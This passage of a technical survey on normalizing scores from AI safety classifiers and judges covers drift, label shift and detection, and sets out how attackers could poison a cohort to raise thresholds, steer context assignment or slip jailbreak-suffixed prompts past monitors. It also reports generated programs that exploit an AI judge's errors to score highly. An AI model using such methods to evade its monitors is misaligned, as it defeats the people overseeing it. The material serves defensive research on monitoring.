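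AUROC can help diagnose why a detector misses attacks, but it needs to be read alongside the detection rate. On Llama-3, the detectors MTK and HiddenDetect both missed nearly all added-string attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. MTK's AUROC for these attacks was 0.918, so a looser threshold would catch them but raise more false alarms. HiddenDetect's was 0.09, which means it scored a harmless prompt above an attack about 91% of the time.

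Guard models are probably less likely than Zhang and colleagues' probes to lose so much of their ability to rank unsafe items above safe ones. Each probe learned from only about 700 to 1,100 labelled items, and the benchmark answers could often be guessed from the image alone. A probe could therefore learn what unsafe photographs look like in one benchmark and nothing that applied to the other. Guard models learn from larger and more varied data, and translating users' requests hardly changed the error rates of the strongest ones. However, those tests covered languages the models know well, and they provide little evidence about how the models handle new kinds of harm.

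### Tests on text

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, directly tested subtracting each language's mean score. They used pairs of better and worse answers, in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages, and had four reward models score the worse answer in each pair. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. On safety questions, one reward model accepted 23% of the worse answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian at the same threshold. For example, an answer that agreed with the premise of the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" scored −4.5 in English and 3.6 in Ukrainian.

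The researchers set a threshold that accepted half of all answers and compared the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates. Subtracting each language's offset reduced the gap from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points on average, and from 36.9 to 12.2 on safety questions.

Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in spread. The standard deviation of scores was 5.9 in English but 4.7 in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Dividing each language's scores by their standard deviation might help, but the paper does not test this. About 19% of the remaining variance came from particular items that scored unusually high or low in particular languages, which no single correction per language can remove.

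The test favours normalization in three ways. Every language had the same content, so subtracting the offsets could not remove real differences in quality. The researchers estimated the offsets from the same scores they then corrected. They measured whether acceptance rates were equal, not whether the models accepted the right answers.

Correcting by language also requires identifying the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard language-identification tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and applying the English threshold raised acceptance from 50% to 75%. People who mix languages in ordinary conversation would also sometimes get the wrong correction.

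*Omnilingual MT* (2026) uses a class-pure cohort for text. The project built translation systems for 1,600 languages and tested whether translation made sentences more toxic. For each language, it computed a toxicity classifier's mean raw score on sentences known to be harmless and subtracted that mean from that language's scores. It then set a separate threshold for each pair of languages, so that about 5% of harmless translations would exceed it. This shows that a developer can build such a cohort for some 200 languages, but the paper does not compare results with and without the subtraction. The subtraction can matter only where several language pairs share a threshold. If a pair has its own threshold, the subtraction moves the scores and the threshold by the same amount, so the same translations exceed it.

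The choice of raw scores over probabilities is sensible because guard models' probabilities tend to cluster at the extremes. Liu and colleagues found that on one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. Suppose a guard model gives every prompt a probability of either 0.01 or 0.99, and 2% of harmless prompts in one language get 0.99. The harmless cohort has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so a harmful prompt at 0.99 gets a normalized score of 7. In another language, 10% of harmless prompts get 0.99, and the same harmful prompt gets a normalized score of 3. With a threshold of 5, the monitor could never flag anything in the second language, since no prompt gets a probability above 0.99. Raw scores might still separate harmful prompts from false alarms that have the same probability.

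Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, which corrects scores using a single reference input. They gave the guard model an input with no content, measured how far its verdict leaned toward "safe" or "unsafe", and removed that lean from every score. This improved calibration for prompts, but for responses, dividing the raw scores by one constant worked better. An empty input carries no information about a language or a group of users, so contextual calibration corrects every context by the same amount.

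*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) tested standardizing by domain in a related task, detecting machine-written text. The test covered eight kinds of text, including news, recipes and Reddit posts, with thresholds set to flag only 0.1% of human writing. A single classifier for all eight kinds detected 28.8% of machine-written texts. Separate classifiers for each kind, using features standardized by that kind's mean and standard deviation, detected 47.7%. The comparison does not show how much of this gain came from standardizing and how much from using separate classifiers.

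An existing detector that had no training on these texts and used one threshold for all of them did better than either, with a detection rate of 50.5%. Setting separate thresholds for texts of different lengths lowered that rate to 46.7%. Cui and colleagues combined the general detector's score with the output of the separate classifiers and reached 55.5%, the best result among the detectors that kept false positives low in every kind of text. Those classifiers learned from labelled human and machine-written examples of all eight kinds, and a cohort of human writing alone could not have supplied the machine-written ones.

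## What happens when the traffic mix changes?

A cohort made from recent traffic can keep a monitor's false-positive rate steady when users bring new topics or languages, but it makes the monitor miss more when harmful requests become common. A fixed set of harmless examples avoids those extra misses, but the false-positive rate can then drift when topics or languages change. Developers often cannot tell from unlabelled scores which change has happened, so those who automatically update a cohort with recent traffic are assuming that harmful requests have not become more common.

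### Kinds of change

The topics or languages in the traffic can change. The share of harmful items can also change while harmful and harmless items each look the same as before, which statisticians call label shift. The meaning of a score can change too, when the developer replaces the classifier, edits its instructions or adopts a new policy. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for a judge's loss of agreement with the human policy it should apply, and notes that this can happen even if the judge doesn't change.

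A frozen cohort is a set of harmless items that the developer scores once, keeping the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A continuously updated cohort is made up of the most recent items, which are usually unlabeled.

| Change | Frozen harmless cohort | Updated unlabelled cohort |
|---|---|---|
| New topic or language | Leaves the new offset in place, so the FPR changes | Removes the offset once enough new items arrive |
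| More harmful items | TPR and FPR stay the same | Threshold rises and the monitor misses more |
| New classifier or instructions | Wrong until the developer rescores the items | Removes a shift or a change of scale, but can hide a worse ranking |
| New policy | Scores still follow the old policy | Scores still follow the old policy |

A developer who replaces a classifier can keep the same frozen items, run them through the new classifier, and recompute the mean and standard deviation of their scores.

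### How harmful items distort a cohort

Suppose a share p of the cohort is harmful. Harmless scores have mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and harmful scores have mean μ₁ and variance σ₁². The cohort's mean is

m = (1 − p)μ₀ + pμ₁.

Its variance is the average squared score minus m². The average squared score is (1 − p)(σ₀² + μ₀²) + p(σ₁² + μ₁²), so the variance is

v = (1 − p)σ₀² + pσ₁² + p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

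The last term comes from the distance between the two classes. It makes the cohort's spread larger than the spread within either class.

For example, suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and harmful scores with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. If a share p of the cohort is harmful, the cohort scores have mean m = 3p and variance v = 1 + 9p(1 − p). The monitor raises an alarm when a score is more than two cohort standard deviations above the cohort mean. The table assumes that the traffic and the cohort contain the same share of harmful items.

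| Share harmful | Cohort mean | Cohort SD | Threshold | TPR | FPR | Harmful items caught per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pure cohort) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 84% | 2.3% | – |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 2.12 | 81% | 1.7% | 8 of 10 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 1.19 | 2.54 | 68% | 0.6% | 34 of 50 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.35 | 2.99 | 50% | 0.1% | 50 of 100 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 1.56 | 3.72 | 23% | 0.01% | 47 of 200 |

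At 1%, the contamination does little damage. But when the harmful share doubles from 10% to 20%, the monitor catches slightly fewer harmful requests, and the number it misses rises from 50 to 153 per 1,000 requests. Total alarms fall from about 52 to 47, so a team that tracks alarms might conclude that misuse had declined.

A better classifier would not solve this. If the class means are d apart instead of 3, the threshold when 20% of requests are harmful is 0.2d + 2√(1 + 0.16d²). This is greater than 0.2d + 0.8d = d, the mean of the harmful scores, so the monitor misses more than half of harmful requests however well the classifier separates the classes. Replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and a rescaled interquartile range, which are less sensitive to extreme scores, would raise detection in the example from 23% to 44%, compared with 84% for a cohort of only harmless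 requests, whatever share of the traffic is harmful.

A cohort chosen by similarity can contain a much larger share of harmful items than the traffic does, as happened with the fake-speech detector.

### Keeping an updated cohort harmless

A developer might try to keep harmful requests out of the cohort by adding only requests that did not raise an alarm. This also excludes the highest-scoring harmless requests, which lowers the cohort's mean and standard deviation and therefore the threshold. In the example, with entirely harmless traffic, the threshold falls from 2.00 to 1.83 after one update and eventually settles at 1.73, which raises the FPR from 2.3% to 4.2%. Any harmful requests that the monitor misses still enter the cohort.

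Knowing the true outcomes avoids both problems. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, studied monitors that predict whether a robot will fail at a task. After each successful attempt, their system adjusts its threshold τ by

τ ← τ + 0.05 × (A − 0.1),

where A is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance when 10% of successes cause alarms.

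In one set of simulated tasks, this rule flagged 94% of failures, with an FPR of 8.2%. When Jadhav and colleagues updated the threshold after every attempt, including failures, the monitor flagged only 29% of failures and its FPR fell to 0.5%. The second rule is designed to flag 10% of all attempts. If 40% of attempts fail, a monitor that flags 10% can catch at most a quarter of the failures.

Even the success-only rule had an FPR of 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together and failures became common. The rule also requires someone to judge the outcome of every attempt, which is easier for a robot picking up a bowl than for a chatbot request that may have been malicious.

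### One cohort for several languages

Pooling traffic from several languages causes a related problem, even if all of it is harmless. Suppose harmless English scores have mean 0, harmless Thai scores have mean 1, both have a standard deviation of 1, and each language supplies half the traffic. The pooled mean is 0.5 and the pooled standard deviation is 1.12, so the threshold, two standard deviations above the mean, is 2.74. The FPR is then 0.3% in English and 4.1% in Thai. Separate cohorts would give 2.3% in both.

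The pooled threshold also depends on how many people use each language. If more English speakers join and Thai drops to 10% of the traffic, the threshold falls to 2.19 and the FPR in Thai rises to 11.7%. Thai speakers would then have nearly three times as many harmless requests flagged as before.

Separate cohorts solve this only if each language has enough data. With n harmless scores and a standard deviation of 1, the mean has a typical error of 1/√n and the standard deviation one of about 1/√(2n). A threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations therefore has a typical error of

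√(1/n + 4/(2n)) = √(3/n).

With 500 scores, this is 0.08, and the FPR would typically lie between 1.9% and 2.7%. With 20 scores, it is 0.39, and the FPR would typically lie between 0.8% and 5.4%. A language with 20 requests a day takes 25 days to supply 500 scores, so a cohort large enough to be precise will include scores that are weeks old.

Pooling can also hide a change confined to one group. Li simulated a drop in answer quality in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when an expensive judge scored 30% of the answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same number of judgments from that judge.

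### Correcting for a new share of harmful items

If only the share of harmful items has changed, a frozen cohort of harmless items keeps the error rates steady, but the probability that an item with a given score is harmful changes with that share. A developer who needs probabilities must adjust them for the new share.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is harmful are its likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds for the traffic as a whole. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. If π is the harmful share in the classifier's training data and π′ is the new share, then

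new log-odds = old log-odds + log[π′/(1 − π′)] − log[π/(1 − π)].

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items gives a request a 0.95 probability of being harmful, which is 2.94 in log-odds. If only 1% of live requests are harmful, the correction subtracts 4.60, leaving −1.65, a probability of 0.16.

The developer rarely knows the new share. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from unlabelled items with an expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm:

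1. Start with the harmful share in the training data.
2. Correct every item's probability using the current estimate of the share.
3. Take the average corrected probability as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For example, suppose a calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items outputs only 0.9 or 0.1, and 18% of new items get 0.9. The estimated harmful share starts at 50%, falls to 24.4%, then 16.2%, then 13.2%, and eventually settles at 10%. This is correct because, if 10% of items are harmful, 90% of the harmful items and 10% of the harmless ones get 0.9, and each group makes up 9% of all items.

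Saerens and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. When the true share of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, and correcting the probabilities raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%. An error of a few percentage points makes little difference there, but it matters more for a monitor of rare misuse. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and the estimate is 1%, every item's estimated odds of harm will be about ten times too high.

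This correction moves scores in the opposite direction from updating the cohort. In the earlier example, the log-likelihood ratio of a score s is 3s − 4.5. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the best threshold is the score at which the probability of harm is 50%. As the harmful share rises from 1% to 20%, that threshold falls from 3.03 to 1.96, because a high score is more likely to come from a real attack. Updating the cohort instead raises the threshold from 2.12 to 3.72.

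The label-shift correction fails when a new language raises the scores of harmless requests. Suppose all the new traffic is harmless but has a mean score of 1 instead of 0. Because EM can adjust only the harmful share to fit the higher scores, it would estimate that about 21% of these requests are harmful. The correction would then raise scores that were already too high, whereas an updated cohort would remove the offset.

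The method also needs accurate, well-calibrated probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) says later work rarely mentions this requirement. A common calibration method, temperature scaling, divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one constant. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that, on an image dataset, temperature scaling left the average predictions systematically different from the true class shares, even when the shares had not changed. Such a bias could lead EM to estimate a shift when none had occurred.

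If an earlier filter gives the correct class a probability of zero, changing the assumed share of that class cannot raise that probability. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports a simulation in which the estimated shares became steadily less accurate as a filter excluded the correct class more often.

### Detecting a shift in scores

A developer has to detect a shift before correcting for it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a shift monitor on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller classifiers. The monitor keeps the first 100 or 200 scores as a fixed reference and compares them with the same number of the most recent scores.

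The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest difference, at any cutoff, between the share of reference scores below the cutoff and the share of latest scores below it. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the latest ones lie below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.30. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams of harmless prompts in which nothing changed.

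Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts, known jailbreaks or text in Singlish. In 694 of 800 tests (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 tests, so the other 106 failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. With windows of 100, the alarm came on average 40 prompts after the change. With Llama Guard 3, across both window lengths, the alarm took 94 prompts for Singlish and 28 for harmful prompts with an optimised string of added text.

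These were large, constructed shifts. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so the monitor was partly detecting a sudden increase in the share of harmful prompts. Leong measured whether the scores changed, not whether the classifiers became less accurate. The difference matters in one of the five conditions, which hid harmful passages in long texts. The test software cut each text to 1,000 characters, so the classifier received only harmless filler in 200 of 300 cases. The monitor still raised alarms.

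Varied harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. One of the smaller classifiers had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on uniform harmless traffic. On a mixture that included conversations, code and creative writing, the rate was 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Leong had already removed prompts that scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts, so unfiltered traffic might be even harder to classify.

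Small, lasting changes are hard to detect with short windows. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected at least 80% of changes only when at least 20% of the traffic came from the new source. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. However, when Leong ran CUSUM twice on mixed harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate hardly changed in one run and approached 100% in the other.

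In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) monitor something closer to accuracy. They point out that the share of requests a classifier blocks cannot reveal harmful requests it lets through. Their system uses the classifier's internal signals to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong, and tracks "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately. They added ten unfamiliar categories of harm, one at a time, to traffic that Llama Guard 3 was screening. The monitor detected every category in all ten runs, typically when the category made up 11.5% of the traffic.

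After an alarm, the system obtains labels for new items, refits the error estimates, and updates its reference only if the repaired system does nearly as well on held-out items as it did before the change. This succeeded in 79 of 100 cases within a limited labelling budget. Sandoval and Topcu also simulated their shifts, and some losses of accuracy could leave their signal unchanged.

### When reweighting old examples fails

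A developer might respond to an alarm by reweighting old labelled examples to resemble the new traffic. Each old example x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

so an example that has become three times as common counts three times as much. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple model to tell old items from new ones by their embeddings, using 300 old and 200 new items, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

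For three of the four classifiers, reweighting had almost no effect because all 300 estimated weights fell to the same minimum, 0.1. The embeddings have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, enough for the model estimating the weights to separate the old and new items perfectly. It therefore gave every old example almost no chance of appearing in the new traffic.

A standard check for uneven weights would have missed this, because the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², was close to its maximum of 300, which is usually a good sign. A control experiment suggests that the model was fitting noise. When Leong randomly split unchanged data for one of the affected classifiers, the model told the two halves apart with 94% accuracy on its training items but did no better than chance on held-out items.

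Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped. Leong used the weights in a method that outputs a set of possible labels meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. On the jailbreak prompts, the share of sets containing the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both models. The old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so even correct weights would not have satisfied the method's assumption that only the mix of inputs had changed.

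### Changes in live systems

Published evidence from live monitors is scarce, and no study appears to have followed a safety monitor's scores through months of real traffic. The clearest live example of a scorer changing without notice is Perspective API, which many websites and researchers use to score the toxicity of text. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) report that its model changed periodically without version numbers or disclosure. When researchers used a newer version to rescore the outputs in a widely used benchmark, the ranking of language models changed. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on December 31, 2026, so its remaining users will need new thresholds for any replacement.

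*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) also attributes a failure to a change in class shares. It studied systems that reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, testing them on customer-service messages in chronological order. Fine-tuning on earlier traffic failed for messages to Comcast, where the share of borderline matches that were correct had changed. A simple test comparing this share in old and new labelled data raised no false alarm for messages to Amazon, where the share was stable. The study calls the test a prototype.

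A team that tests repeatedly for a change needs a stricter threshold than one that tests once. A common practice is to check after each new score, at the usual 5% significance level, whether the gap between a judge and human ratings has changed. Li found that this raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Newer judges can also be stricter or more lenient than the versions they replace. On the research proposals that Zhang and Yang used, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while Qwen 3.6 was 0.33 more lenient than Qwen 3.5. The two GPT versions disagreed on 33% of proposals at the decision threshold, and a conversion fitted to 48 anchor proposals reduced this to 19%. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so subtracting a single offset would have made the mismatch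 worse for one of those groups.

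## What can an attacker do to a normalized score?

When a monitor uses a fixed threshold, an attacker can change only the score of their own request. If the monitor normalizes scores, the attacker may also move the threshold by adding items to the cohort or influencing which cohort the monitor uses. In tests on other systems that learn from incoming data, attackers sometimes succeeded by controlling only 5% to 15% of that data. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on an AI judge or safety classifier, so the size of the risk there is uncertain. Normalization also can't repair a raw score that an attacker has manipulated.

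### What normalization lets an attacker influence

A cohort of recent traffic includes whatever the attacker sends. An attacker can raise the threshold by sending high-scoring requests. The threshold also rises when misuse becomes common, but an attacker can choose when the requests arrive and how high they score. An attacker can also cause false alarms by sending requests that score near the mean, which lowers the threshold. If planted scores at exactly the mean make up half of an otherwise standard normal cohort, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean falls from 2 to 1.41, and the false-positive rate rises from 2.3% to 7.9%. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes a related attack, in which junk data causes so many false alarms that the operator turns the system off.

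When each context has its own cohort, an item's normalized score depends on which context the monitor assigns it to, so a user who can influence that assignment can get the most lenient threshold. Suppose the threshold is a raw score of 0.5 for English and 0.8 for a language in which harmless requests often score high. A request that scores 0.7 then raises an alarm only if the monitor classifies it as English. Language-identification tools misclassify text even without an attacker, as they did with Hindi content wrapped in English.

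With AS-norm, an item's normalized score also depends on which cohort members count as its neighbours. Suppose a cohort has 100,000 requests and the monitor uses the nearest 100. Fifty planted requests on one topic would be only 0.05% of the cohort, but they could supply half of the neighbours for other requests on that topic. The cohort's overall mean would hardly change, so a developer who checked only the mean would not notice. Even random changes to a reference set can alter a detector's results, as they did for MTK, and an attacker would choose the changes deliberately.

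### How far planted scores move the threshold

Suppose harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution and an attacker replaces a share p of the cohort with scores of 10. The cohort's mean becomes 10p and its variance (1 − p)(1 + 100p). The table compares the usual threshold with one based on the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median. For normally distributed scores, 1.48 times the MAD equals the standard deviation.

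| Share planted | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Median + 2 scaled MADs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 13.9 | 6.7 |

With 20% planted, the usual threshold is higher than the planted scores. More extreme planted scores also raise the usual threshold more. If the planted 1% scored 100 instead of 10, it would rise from 2.9 to 21, while the median-based threshold would stay at 2.0.

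Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move a statistic arbitrarily far. A single extreme score can do so for a mean or standard deviation, however large the cohort, so the breakdown point of both is effectively zero. The breakdown point is 25% for the interquartile range and 50% for the median and the MAD.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the threshold stays finite. If harmful items score 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.0 catches 84% of them. If an attacker plants 20% of the cohort, the median-based threshold rises and catches only 47%, and with 40% planted it catches almost none. Robust statistics also protect little against moderately high planted scores, since a score of 1.5 shifts the median as much as a score of 10. An attacker who raises the scores slowly can make each new cohort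 look much like the last.

AS-norm weakens the guarantee further because the breakdown point then applies only to the neighbours. In the example with 100 neighbours, an attacker can control the median for one topic by planting about 50 items, even though the cohort has 100,000 members.

When scores lie between 0 and 1, one item can move the mean of an n-item cohort by at most 1/n, but an attacker can still do serious damage by planting several. If harmless scores have a mean and standard deviation of 0.05 each, the usual threshold of two standard deviations above the mean is 0.15. Planting scores of 1.0 in 5% of the cohort raises the threshold to 0.52. At 20%, it slightly exceeds 1, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. Logits are unbounded, so a developer who uses them should cap extreme values before computing the cohort's statistics.

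### Network monitors that learn from live traffic

The clearest measurements come from systems that detect attacks on computer networks. Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that represents each web request as a point, averages the latest n points, and flags any request farther than a fixed radius from that average. Like an updated cohort, the detector learns from unlabelled traffic.

If the detector keeps every point it has accepted, an attacker must plant at least n(e^D − 1) points to move its average by D radii, where n is the number of points at the start. If it keeps only the latest n points, about nD planted points are enough. Moving the average by three radii takes at least 19n points in the first case and about 3n in the second. But a detector that keeps every point also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes.

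Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic gives much stronger protection. Suppose a share ν of new points comes from the attacker. The detector ignores points outside the radius, so each planted point can pull the average forward by at most one radius, divided by n. Ordinary points pull it back by D, divided by n, on average. The pulls balance when

ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can therefore move the average by only about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts.

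Some attacks need little more than that. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of exploit against real web traffic and found that the exploits lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary. An attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic for the detector to accept them. For an exploit predicted to need 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

This limit depends on the radius staying fixed. Cohort normalization also re-estimates the spread, so planted items can widen the range of scores that count as normal, and the same formula no longer applies.

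Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) measured an attack on the spread in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. Their detector learns how traffic in a backbone network usually varies and flags other kinds of variation, so an attacker who adds erratic traffic one week can make an attack the next week look normal. The detector missed 4% of attacks when it learned from clean data and 24% when the added traffic raised the volume on the affected links by 10% on average. In a slower "boiling frog" version, increases of 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tests three poisoning schemes and develops a defence.

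These studies are more than 15 years old, and their detectors are much simpler than a language model. The comparison is still useful because a cohort's mean and standard deviation are as simple as those detectors, whatever model produced the scores.

### Poisoned batches of images

A more recent parallel is test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it is processing. One common method normalizes the network's internal signals using their mean and standard deviation, recomputed for each batch. This is the Z-norm formula, applied in many layers.

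Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, planted 10 malicious images in batches of 200. On a benchmark derived from the ImageNet collection, this made the classifier give another, unaltered image the attacker's chosen label in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. On a benchmark of smaller images, the same share of planted images succeeded in only 23% to 26% of trials. When the goal was to cause errors across the whole batch, 20 planted images raised the error rate on the other ImageNet images from 48% to 79% for one method.

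Their attacker knew the network's parameters and could read every other image in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) defines a more realistic test, in which the attacker and ordinary users send separate data to the same adapting model. A score cohort also gives an attacker less control because it has one mean and one standard deviation instead of thousands. The attacker could not easily target one user's request, but changing either number would affect everyone who shares the cohort.

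### Items that match everything

In speaker and face verification, a "master voice" or "master face" is a sample made to match many enrolled people. T-norm should weaken it, because the sample also matches the cohort. If it scores 0.60 against a customer and 0.58 on average against the cohort, with a standard deviation of 0.10, its normalized score is only 0.2. But a sample that matches only a group of similar voices missing from the cohort would have a low cohort mean and a high normalized score.

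*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in image search. The attack slightly altered images so that their embeddings lay close to those of many text queries. On average, such an image ranked first for 85.1% of 25,000 queries. Normalizing each image's similarity to a query by its similarities to a bank of typical queries reduced this share to 0%. This method is closely related to Z-norm.

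Images aimed at one cluster of related queries were much harder to stop. They ranked first for all of those queries without normalization and for 95.3% with it, even though the researchers had not adapted them to the defence. The typical queries in the bank were too different from the targeted queries to reveal that the images matched the targeted ones unusually well. Under a faster version of the defence, which compares images with only part of the bank, the altered images from the general attack reached the top ten for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% under the full version. A system that updates its normalization only periodically has no protection against a new image until the next update.

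The attack's success also depended on whether the attacker knew the target system's embedding model. Without normalization, images built using different models ranked first for about 77% of queries on two systems and for at most 0.2% on two others.

### Manipulating the judge itself

Normalization does not correct an inflated raw score. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) reports that changes of style that preserved an answer's meaning raised AI judges' scores by 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale, with a success rate above 65%. If the cohort has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a change of style that raises an answer's raw score from 6 to 7.5 raises its normalized score from 1.0 to 2.5. If most answers in the cohort used the same trick, the cohort mean would rise too, and answers that didn't use it would get lower normalized scores.

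Other evidence on manipulation is mixed. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), AI judges agreed with human ratings better than the other baseline metrics did, but many kinds of manipulation significantly raised their scores. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) found that simple attacks on judges of images raised scores only to a limited extent. Irrelevant additions such as padding generally failed because the judges treated them as defects. Manipulation could also affect published safety results. Gao (2026) notes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every jailbreak paper uses an automated judge to measure how often attacks succeed.

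Optimizing for a judge's score can exploit the judge's errors even without an attacker. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs in batches of eight, using the two highest-scoring programs from each batch as examples for the next. The score gave equal weight to the pass rate on visible tests and a rating from Claude Opus 4.8. On a task to merge overlapping or touching intervals, two runs of 96 programs each produced 90 and 93 programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests. The winning program merged intervals that do not touch, such as (1, 2) and (3, 4). The judge described the faulty line accurately and cited it as a reason for a perfect rating.

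Comparing each program with the others would not have helped, because nearly all of them had high scores and hidden errors. A faulty program already had a perfect score, so a correct one could not have scored higher.

Gozel also tested a defence in which the judge first solves the task and then compares each program with its solution. On the interval task, no faulty program scored 0.8 or more. On a task about reading durations, the judge's solution was wrong, and the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 to 50 and from 41 to 75. A developer can check for this risk in advance by asking the judge to solve the tasks. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three. With Haiku as the judge and no defence, only 4 of 96 programs had high scores and hidden errors. Neither model solved the duration task. Gozel used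 only four tasks, and two of them showed no problem.

### Protecting the cohort

Attackers can't add anything to a frozen cohort of harmless items that the developer has checked by hand, but the cohort becomes outdated. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long-running monitors whose harmless traffic drifts, but users can then influence the reference again.

A compromise is to blend frozen and recent statistics. Wu and colleagues gave 60% of the weight to statistics from training and 40% to the current batch. When 20 of 200 images were planted, this reduced the attack's success rate to about 20% on networks already trained to resist malicious images, with little loss of accuracy. In the example with 5% of the cohort planted with scores of 10, the same blend would put the threshold at 3.6 instead of 5.3. But it would correct only 40% of a real offset in a new language.

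Developers can also limit how much each user contributes to the cohort. If each account may supply one item to a cohort of 10,000, an attacker needs 500 accounts to plant 5% of the items. The limit helps only if accounts are hard to create, and it helps less with AS-norm, where 50 accounts might control the neighbours for one topic.

Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for a day or so before using it, and stopping updates if the false-positive rate rises too far. The false-positive check works for their detector because an attacker who moves its average pushes ordinary requests outside the boundary. For a normalized safety score, planted high scores raise the threshold and lower the false-positive rate, so the check would miss them. A better check is to run the monitor on a fixed set of known harmful items after each update and reject the update if the monitor catches fewer than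 before.

A fixed upper limit on the raw threshold guards against all three kinds of influence. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm at any raw score above 0.9, regardless of the cohort's statistics. This would cause extra false positives in contexts where harmless requests often score that high. When an item's context is unclear, the monitor could also apply the strictest plausible threshold, but that can add false positives too. If harmless scores average 0 in English and 1 in Thai, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, applying the English threshold of 2 to Thai requests raises their false-positive rate from 2.3% to 15.9%.

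Monitoring the score distribution can miss both gradual contamination and successful evasion. In one of Leong's simulations, the share of unfamiliar prompts rose to 15% over 50 prompts. The shift monitor detected this in 33% to 57% of streams, depending on how Leong set the alarm threshold. When the share rose to 25%, it detected the change in 93% to 100% of streams. Leong also tested 22 prompts whose added text had gotten them past a safety classifier built on the language model DeBERTa. Their scores were so similar to those of harmless prompts that the shift monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3 scored the same prompts as more dangerous, and a monitor of its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

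### When two classifiers disagree

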